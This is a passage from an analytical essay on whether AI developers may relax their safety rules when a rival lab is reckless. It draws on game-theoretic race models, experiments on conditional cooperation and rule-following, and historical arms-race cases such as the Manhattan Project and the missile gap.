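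*Racing to the precipice* also finds, surprisingly, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. This is probably because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a little less caution could put it in front. The result is a difficulty for the narrow reading, which requires evidence about the rival that others can check. Information looks better in later models because they let developers respond to what they learn.

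### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its own version of a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. If nobody passes that point, the developers compete for a prize. Developer *i*, whose looseness is *x<sub>i</sub>*, wins with probability

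*x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>α</sup> / (the sum of *x*<sup>α</sup> over all the developers).

The number α measures how decisive an advantage is. If α is 3, a developer whose restrictions are 10% looser than its only rival's has about 1.3 to 1 odds of winning. If α is 30, its odds are about 17 to 1.

A developer that is stricter than its rival can always gain by loosening its restrictions. This improves its chance of winning and adds no danger, because the rival's looser system already determines whether the catastrophe happens. In equilibrium, all developers are therefore equally loose. The possible equilibrium levels of looseness depend only on the developer that values winning most, so replacing one of the others with a more careful company doesn't change them.

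Polborn works through a case in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. Suppose the most reckless developer values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. With two developers, his formula gives a 7% chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium when α is 3, and 42% when α is 30. With five developers, the figures are 4% and 32%, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one. A single developer would have no reason to take any risk. The most reckless choice available is always an equilibrium too, so the chance of catastrophe could be higher than these figures.

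In the model, a careful developer can't make anyone safer by winning. Loosening its restrictions would therefore prevent no disaster, so the prevent-disaster clause gives it no reason to loosen them. The model seems to support the exception because the developer can drop to its rival's level without making anyone less safe. But that lets the developer argue at most that its sacrifice does no good, which is Parfit's reason for letting some rules lapse.

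Even that defence assumes that a single unknown threshold applies to everyone's technology. Nuclear physics works the same way in every country, but two AI systems can have different faults. If they do, a second loosely restricted system adds another chance of disaster, so the careful developer's restraint does some good after all.

### When each developer thinks it is the safer one

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses the term "benevolent preemption" for deploying AI first because one believes a rival's safety measures are worse. In his model, two players decide whether to deploy a system that would give the winner nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it.

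Suppose, using invented numbers, that deploying a system costs 100, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and either system has an 80% chance of being safe. If the system is worth *V*, a player that deploys first expects 0.8*V* − 200 − 100. If the rival deploys first, the player expects −200. The expected loss of 200 from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so the player prefers to go first whenever *V* is above 125, and a larger catastrophe would not change that. But deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 375. Tan calls the range between 125 and 375 the "suicide region", where players deploy at an expected loss because letting the rival deploy would be worse for them.

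Now suppose that each player believes its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has only an 80% chance. To each player, going first seems to reduce the expected loss from a catastrophe by 50. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium", and it lowers the value at which a player prefers to go first from 125 to 59. If each player puts its own chance at 90%, both will deploy a system of any positive value. The premium also grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the players who fear AI most have the strongest reason to deploy first.

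If one player's system really is safer, the premium reflects a lower risk, and a consequentialist should count it. But both players can believe their own system is safer, and at most one can be right. In the example both are wrong, because the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever goes first. The broad reading would permit both to act on their belief. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, though Amodei denies that his company's strategy is to rush.

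The catastrophe cancels out only because of the model's assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at once, with no further safety research. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both could spend the time making their systems safer, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon gives a more hopeful result for players who have not yet started to race. In that model, restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

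### Whether racing makes the rival race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is not in the interest of any major power. It starts with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and revises them in three steps. The table shows one country's payoff in each situation.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
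| Payoffs that supporters of racing assume | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row, a country does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. If the payoffs in that row are taken literally, a country does better on average by holding back whenever the chance that the other will do the same is above one in three. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the trust actually required could be much higher or lower.

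They also argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, because it can convince the opponent that it must race to avoid domination and that an agreement to hold back is not feasible. A country that prepares for a race it believes is unavoidable can therefore cause one. If every developer accepted the broad reading, the effect would be similar even before anyone sped up, because each would know that its rival was allowed to break safety rules on suspicion alone.

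However, the table does not support restraint against a rival that will race whatever happens. Holding back alone is worth 0 in every row, and racing is worth at least 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. They also leave out the possibility that human extinction is far worse than domination by a rival. If it is, holding back alone could be better than a race between two countries, provided that one racer is less likely than two to cause extinction.

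*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when trust of this kind could last between two companies that care only about profit. The companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster is a risk whenever the more capable company is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, they might race or both keep to the pace of safety research ("pacing"). When the danger is high enough, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not, since a leader would gain by pausing even against a rival that never slows down.

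Greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's, because the timing differs. Fudenberg and Koh let a company slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again, while Tan's players make one irreversible choice. Development over several years looks more like the first model, though the last days before the release of a decisive system may look more like the second. Even in the first model, the leader keeps racing if AI is already far ahead of safety research, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

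One way to sustain pacing is for both companies to keep to the safe pace until either breaks away, and then to race forever. This supports giving developers some right to respond to a reckless rival, because a rival interested only in profit would lose less by breaking away if the careful company could never speed up. But under this strategy a company speeds up only after it observes a breach, not because it predicts that the rival's system will be dangerous. A mistaken response would also be permanent. If the companies had a 5% chance each year of mistaking innocent behaviour for a breach, they would have a 40% chance of starting a permanent race within ten years (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>).

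Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a longer delay lets a cheat build a larger lead before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing fails if the delay is too long. Armstrong and his colleagues found the opposite, that more information about rivals increases the danger. Teams in their model choose their precautions once, so they can use that information only to calculate how much risk to take. Companies that keep adjusting can also use it to enforce restraint. AI developers adjust constantly, so the later result is the better guide for a rule about them.

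### Three labs that share one danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds a numerical model of a race between three labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses what share to spend on making its AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

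The danger rises with AI's capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three labs have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

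Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, a running total *H* that gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. He calculates how much hazard a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. If one rule sets the same pace for all the labs, the threshold is 0.0025, which covers the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab requires about 0.083, or 33 times as much, because it takes account of only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds and because the delay reduces its chance of winning the prize.

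| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that can delay AI by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Requiring labs to spend more on safety still leaves a high risk of catastrophe if they race. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe in a race falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. The labs offset part of the benefit by raising their spending on capability to the remaining 75%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the probability is 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House agreement that six companies signed in September would not slow a race, because it provides for audits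 but sets no limit on speed.

He also calculates what happens if only one lab holds back and its two rivals respond as they like.

| Restrained lab's spending on capability | Rivals' spending on capability | Catastrophe if one lab holds back | Catastrophe if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
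| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab holds back, the probability falls from 75% to 57%. That is a very large fall for something a single company can do without anyone's agreement, though Gan stresses how much less it achieves than a common rule. Most of the fall does not depend on the rivals' response. Total hazard in the model is the average of the three labs' hazards, so if the rivals had gone on spending 50%, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%. Each lab that holds back makes everyone safer, even when a reckless one refuses to. If two labs held back and the third kept racing at 50%, the probability would be about 39%.

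This is the reverse of Polborn's result, in which a careful developer's restraint achieves nothing while a rival is looser. AI probably falls between the two. Labs use similar methods, so their systems will all share some faults, but each lab can also make its own mistakes. The more the dangers differ from lab to lab, the more good a single lab does by keeping its rules.

The 75% figure is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. He also assumes that racing labs spend 50% on capability, and adjusts the value of arriving early until they choose to. When he starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If the starting probability is below about 12%, no value of arriving early makes labs choose 50%. The gap between racing and a common rule is therefore better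 supported than any one probability.

The model also assumes that all three labs are equally dangerous at a given speed and that none can use an early victory to stop the others. A developer that claims to be much safer than its rival, and has a plan for containing the rival's system, can fairly object that the model leaves out its case. But the labs in the model race only for commercial reasons. If arriving early counts for twice as much in the contest, they devote 95% of their computing power to capability, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81%. A moral reason to win, added to the commercial one, might push them in the same direction.

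### What a careful company can do by staying in the race

A careful company can keep developing AI at the pace its safety rules allow, rather than racing or leaving the field, and some models suggest that this would help.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. With enough competitors, companies race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

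But if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. UChicago Harris also reports that a government project that put safety before speed could make private companies more cautious. So adding a developer can lower the risk, as long as the newcomer is careful. The result supports a company that stays at the frontier and keeps its safety rules, but not one that breaks them to get ahead, because competitors slow down in response to the commitment to go slowly.

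Rivals do not always slow down in response. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint makes competitors slow down only if the prize is large compared with what they would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With his main figures, a small amount of restraint doesn't change their speed, but they slow down if one lab holds back a great deal. A careful developer can't be sure that rivals will follow its example, but in this model restraint makes its own system less dangerous whether or not they do.

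### Five developers and one mistake

A race can also begin through an honest mistake. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. Each judges whether the step would do more good than harm, but all of them make errors. The person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, so the group takes the step more often than it should.

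Suppose that five developers accept the exception, and that when no emergency exists, each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that one does. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The chance that at least one wrongly invokes the exception is therefore

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67%.

If five developers each judge correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 67%. With ten developers, it is about 89%.

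Tan applies the curse's name to the saviour premium, but ordinary error is enough to cause the curse, even if no one competes or overrates their own safety. Bias in a developer's own favour would raise the 20%.

The calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same false rumour about a rival, their mistakes would tend to coincide. The chance of at least one mistake would fall, to as little as 20%, but all five might then break their rules at once.

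Having more developers helps when the emergency is real and any one of them could end it. If each of the five had an 80% chance of recognising it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99.97%. A code should therefore give developers more freedom to act alone when a mistake would do little damage. Any of them should be free to warn a regulator, for example, because the regulator can investigate and dismiss a false alarm, whereas a race started by a false alarm is much harder to undo.

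Outside review of a developer's judgement before the developer acts also weakens the curse. If reviewers caught three of every four mistakes, each developer's chance of wrongly invoking the exception would fall from 20% to 5%, and the chance that at least one of the five did so would fall from 67% to 23%.

### Three codes compared

These results allow a comparison of a code with no exception for reckless rivals, one with the narrow reading and one with the broad reading. Suppose the probability of catastrophe for Gan's three labs is 6% if all of them keep the rules and 75% if they race. Suppose also that one mistaken use of the exception sets off a full race, and that each lab makes that mistake 20% of the time under the broad reading and 5% of the time under the narrow one. If no real emergency exists, the codes compare as follows.

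| Code | Chance that at least one lab wrongly invokes the exception | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | 0% | 6% |
| Narrow reading | 14% | 16% |
| Broad reading | 49% | 40% |

A code with no exception always looks best if nobody ever needs to break the rules. So suppose real emergencies sometimes occur, in which catastrophe is certain unless a lab breaks its rules. The broad reading lets labs prevent nine in ten of these catastrophes. The narrow reading lets them prevent only half, because the evidence often comes too late or others can't check it. On these figures, a code with no exception is best if real emergencies make up less than about 16% of cases. The narrow reading is best between 16% and 37%, and the broad reading is best above that.

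The comparison overstates the risk of the narrow reading, which permits only the least harmful act that would probably work. A lab that invoked it by mistake might delay one safety test or share a rival's secret with a regulator, and neither would necessarily start a full race. If each false alarm raised the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points instead of 69, the narrow reading would do better than no exception when real emergencies made up more than about 3% of cases, and better than the broad reading when they made up less than about 45%.

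All these error rates are invented, and different ones would move the boundaries. Someone who thinks that developers judge their rivals almost perfectly, or that most reckless rivals are certain to cause a catastrophe soon, should prefer the broad reading. As before, the size of the danger does not determine which reading is better, because a larger danger also makes false alarms more harmful.

The strongest argument for an exception comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies can sustain restraint by threatening to race. A code can keep part of that threat without letting anyone break a safety rule. A company that had agreed to develop AI more slowly than its own rules required could return to its normal speed after verifying that its rival had broken the agreement. It would still test its models and hold back any whose safeguards didn't work. This threat is weaker than a threat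 to race at full speed, so it would deter fewer rivals, but a company that carried it out by mistake would still have its safeguards in place.

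## What experiments show about people whose rival takes risks

Nobody has measured how often AI companies would misuse an exception that let them break their safety rules when a rival is reckless. But psychologists and economists have studied how ordinary people behave when a competitor takes risks or when they have an excuse to be selfish. The case against the broad reading assumes that people in these situations lower their standards too easily.

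### A race between two imaginary companies

The experiment closest to the careful developer's situation appears in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both participants chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize.

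Unsafe development also earned more points in each round, whatever the rival did.

| Participant's points per round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback, which could wipe out everything a participant had earned in the race. Only participants who won or tied faced this risk. It equalled the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

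In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two participants who always choose Safe expect 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe expect about 7. But someone who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize at a 10% risk and expects about 99 points. So each participant gains by being slightly less careful than the other, although both lose heavily if both are reckless. When the maximum risk is only 10%, however, two participants who always choose Unsafe expect about 61 points each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

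Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that there would be less Unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, and that participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would help explain their behavior. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% version later, and its higher rate of Unsafe play suggests that participants responded to danger, but not in proportion to it.

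The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe (coefficient 0.607; e<sup>0.607</sup> ≈ 1.8). If the chance was 50% after a Safe move by the rival, it would be about 65% after an Unsafe one.

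Falling behind mattered too, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant when the analysis took account of first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). The pattern did not appear among participants who had just chosen Unsafe.

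Even the rival's influence is less certain than the main result suggests. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, the coefficient fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Each participant's choices also affected the rival's later choices, so similar choices do not prove that either was reacting to the other. For this reason, Fernández Domingos and Han describe their findings as associations, and they stress that they had not planned these analyses in advance.

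The experiment also leaves out most of what makes the developer's decision a moral one. A setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the public. Participants might have been more careful with other people's lives, or less careful because someone else would bear most of the harm. Nobody had taught them a rule against choosing Unsafe, so they could not break one or claim an exception to it. Everyone had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how many of the Unsafe choices were due to competition.

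### Cooperation that depends on what others do

Economists have spent much longer studying the tendency to match other people's behaviour, using public goods games. In a typical version, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But contributors get back only 0.4 tokens for each one they put in, so a selfish player gives nothing.

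Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked participants in a public goods game how much they would give for each amount the others might give. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about a third were free riders. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found much the same pattern, with very few people contributing a substantial amount regardless of what the others did. A rule that developers must hold back whatever their rivals do therefore requires something that people rarely do unprompted, at least in this game.

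When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually fall. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who want to match the others but give slightly less. Suppose everyone starts by giving 20 tokens and then gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round. After ten such reductions, each person gives only about 7 tokens. Developers who each tried to be nearly as careful as their rivals could lower their standards in the same way, even if none of them was reckless to begin with.

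### Keeping a rule that other people break

People are required to follow a safety rule, whereas contributing to a common pot is a favour. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested whether people keep a rule that costs them money, in experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic task, a participant moves a circle past a traffic light to a finishing line and loses money every second. The experimenters tell participants that the rule is to wait for the green light, but nothing enforces it and jumping the light harms nobody. Between 55% and 70% of people still waited, giving up about half of what they could have earned.

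In one experiment, more than 7,000 people did the task a second time, and most of them could see other circles, which replayed the movements of earlier participants. Among those who saw no other circles, 77% waited at the light. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered the rate by about eight percentage points. When all six of the others broke the rule, 55% of participants still waited, even though the rule had no purpose. This is far from the general breakdown that critics of the broad reading fear.

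Gächter and colleagues also asked a smaller group whether they would wait, depending on how many other people did. About 29% would wait if at most a fifth of others did, and 56% would wait if more than four fifths did. If compliance rises evenly between these two points, and people keep learning the true rate and responding to it, compliance settles at about 38%. By this estimate, knowing that others break a rule reduces compliance considerably but does not eliminate it.

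Other evidence is more favourable to firm rules. Desmet and Engel (2021), in *People are conditional rule followers*, also found that people follow an arbitrary rule more often when more other people do. But learning that few others followed it did not make people less likely to follow it. The traffic light experiment is strong evidence on the other side, because it randomly assigned thousands of people to see different behaviour. Rule-breaking probably spreads in some settings, but this may depend on whether people watch it happen or only hear about it.

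### When people have an excuse

A developer might also misuse the exception without copying anyone, by using the rival as an excuse for something it already wanted to do. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied such excuses in a 2007 experiment. Participants could take $6 or $5 for themselves. Their choice also determined whether another person received $1 or $5, but they could not see which option was better for that person unless they clicked a button. Clicking was free, yet 44% chose without clicking.

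*Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies that used this design and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant. But the rate ranged from 16% to 73%, and some studies in other settings found no effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues) found that the chance to avoid the facts also makes people less generous, reducing altruistic choices by an average of 15.6 percentage points.

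But people sometimes avoid information for reasons other than wanting an excuse. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) reports an experiment in which 878 participants made several such decisions over ten days. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 23% left the charity's share hidden. When they divided it between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20% still left some of the facts hidden. Only about a fifth of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake behaved as if they wanted an excuse, in that they looked at the facts in the other decisions and were generous when they could not avoid seeing what the charity would get. Tho Pesch and colleagues think that much of the remaining ignorance came from inattention or reluctance to make a difficult choice.

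Of the participants, 61% were generous whether or not they could avoid learning the facts, and 19% were selfish either way. Another 17% were generous when they could see everything but selfish when they could choose not to look. On this evidence, most people would not take advantage of an excuse. A minority could still do great damage in an AI race, where a single breach might set off others. If each of five developers independently had a 17% chance of behaving like this last group, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.83<sup>5</sup>). Giving to charity is very different from running an AI company, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the broad reading could fail even if most developers were honest.

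People also use the facts they have selectively. In *Justified ethicality* (2011), Shalvi and colleagues asked participants to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Some rolled three times, although only the first roll was supposed to count. Judging by their reports, they gave the highest of the three, which averages almost 5, whereas an honest report averages 3.5. People who could roll only once lied less. People seem to find it easier to report a number they rolled, even if it should not count, than to make one up.

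A company would be doing something similar if it commissioned three forecasts of the danger from its rival and acted on the most alarming one, even if all three were sincere. The broad reading would let the company rely on whichever forecast it found most convincing. The narrow reading requires evidence that others can check, but that would help only if reviewers could see all three forecasts.

### What it would cost to teach each reading

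These experiments suggest that the broad reading, which lets developers respond to a reckless rival as they see fit, would be easy to teach and internalise. Many people already match what others do, and some already take an excuse when they have one. But the same habits make the rule easy to misuse.

A rule with no exception would be harder to learn, because developers would have to keep it while watching others break it. Even if 90% of developers accepted the rule, as in Hooker's formula, a developer with six rivals would have a 47% chance of facing at least one that did not (1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>). In the traffic light task, only 20% of people said they would wait no matter how many others waited.

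Giving people a reason for the rule, or punishing those who break it, can raise compliance. In a later version of the task, jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, and the share of people who waited rose from 55% to 61%. Adding a 10% chance that jumpers would lose their earnings made almost no further difference, but a 90% chance raised the share to 78%. AI safety rules protect people's lives, so developers might take them more seriously than a traffic-light rule, but breaking them could also be worth billions of dollars. A strict rule would probably need inspections that catch most violations, and the cost of those inspections would be part of the cost of the rule.

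The narrow reading is the most complicated to learn, since developers have to judge four conditions instead of one. But a company can build some of these conditions into its procedures and rely less on the character of its staff. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to see the facts, and fewer still when they saw the facts by default. A company could similarly require a written assessment of the rival, with all the forecasts attached, before anyone drops a safety step. This would also help with inattention, which can do as much damage as a deliberate excuse. Assessments take time and money, but the company would need them only when it wanted to invoke the clause.

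Copying others can also keep people safe. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled their race with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's previous choice after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. When the maximum risk is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy. A code that persuaded some developers to start carefully could therefore get others to follow without having to teach them to choose Safe whatever their rivals do. At 10% and 60%, though, the equilibrium strategies all start with Unsafe, so copying keeps people safe only when the danger to the person who chooses Unsafe is high enough.

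The traffic light experiment also suggests that good examples are weaker than bad ones. Seeing everyone else wait increased compliance only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. But most people were already waiting, so there was less room for improvement.

Copying also makes the first move important. Two players who start with Safe and copy each other will choose Safe for the whole race. If one of them starts with Unsafe because she wrongly believes her rival is reckless, the rival copies her in the next round while she copies the rival's Safe move. They keep alternating, so one player or the other chooses Unsafe in every round. The broad reading would permit that first move based only on her belief.

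## What past races and preventive wars show about judging a rival

Participants who misjudged an opponent in the race experiment lost a couple of pounds at most. Governments have made similar judgements about rivals' nuclear, missile and biological weapons programmes, and have since declassified many of the records. Historians can compare what leaders believed about a rival with what the rival was doing, and see whether the leaders changed course when they learned they were wrong.

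### The race against a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that nuclear chain reactions might lead to a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and physicists who had fled from Hitler feared what he would do with such a bomb. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which at its peak used 0.4% of American GDP.

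*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) reports that Germany considered a similar effort and rejected it in June 1942. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, also could not guarantee that fission wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found physicists' papers in Strasbourg, which gave the Allies their first good evidence of how little Germany had done. By then, the Manhattan Project had kept racing Germany for more than two years after Germany dropped out.

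Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, had joined to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. When it became evident late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal Science, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

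Rotblat also recorded why others stayed. Most often, they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right and to put off any debate until after the first test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these three groups together were still a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. The security chief at Los Alamos made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his example had little chance of persuading anyone.

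Germany surrendered in May 1945. In August the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities in Japan, which had never had a serious nuclear programme. Einstein, who did not work on the bomb, later told the chemist Linus Pauling that the one great mistake of his life was signing the letter to President Roosevelt recommending that atomic bombs be built. He added that the danger of a German bomb gave him some justification.

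Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start the bomb project, given what they knew, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been grave enough to override almost any rule. The narrow reading of the prevent-disaster clause might therefore have allowed them to begin. It would not have allowed them to continue for the same reason after November 1944, and using the bomb against Japan needed a separate justification. Saunders recommends setting an exit condition, and one would have been easy to write in 1941: the project ends if Germany has no programme.

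Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, though this is a guess about what would have happened without it. It is clearer that the United States soon lost its lead, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949 with a great deal of help from spies inside the project. The American effort to build a bomb before Hitler therefore also helped Stalin get one sooner.

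### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), more than a year before the United States did. American officials began to fear a "missile gap". With enough ICBMs, the Soviets could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

A *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department put the likely number of Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 at 140 to 200. The agencies behind such estimates disagreed, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list each agency's forecast from the year before.

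| Source of the forecast | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

By September 1961, the United States had satellite photographs of much of the Soviet Union, and a new *National Intelligence Estimate* put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 missile launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, remembered the true figure as four missiles at a single site, against about 40 American ones. Even if there were 25, the Air Force had forecast eight times that number, the CIA six times and the Army and Navy twice.

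The Air Force made the largest error and also had the most to gain, because it would operate most of the missiles that America built in response. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so they had a reason to be sceptical. The Air Force could have made this error honestly. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, said in an interview for the broadcaster WGBH that it had misread very limited information and had not meant to mislead anyone. In June 1961 the CIA admitted that its missile estimates relied heavily on indirect evidence and on ideas about how the Soviet military thought (CIA 1961).

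Those ideas were wrong too. Ellsberg and his colleagues had assumed that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest, as Hitler had been, and would build missiles as fast as it could. But in the three years after its first test, it built far fewer than it could have. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

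The corrected count did not stop the American build-up. Before the Soviets launched their first satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. In a December 1963 *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, budget director Kermit Gordon discussed a plan to expand the Minuteman ICBM force from 600 in 1964 to 1,200 in 1969. He proposed only to slow the growth slightly while keeping the same final total.

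By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), McNamara said that planners had to prepare for a "worst plausible case". He did not believe that the Soviets were trying to acquire the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but he said the question was in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep its forces strong whatever the Soviets intended. There is a serious case for weapons that can survive an attack, but officials had justified the build-up as a response to Soviet actions, and by 1967 no discovery about the Soviets could have ended it.

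### A rival that really was cheating

Suspicion that a rival will cheat is sometimes correct. In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or possessing such weapons, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

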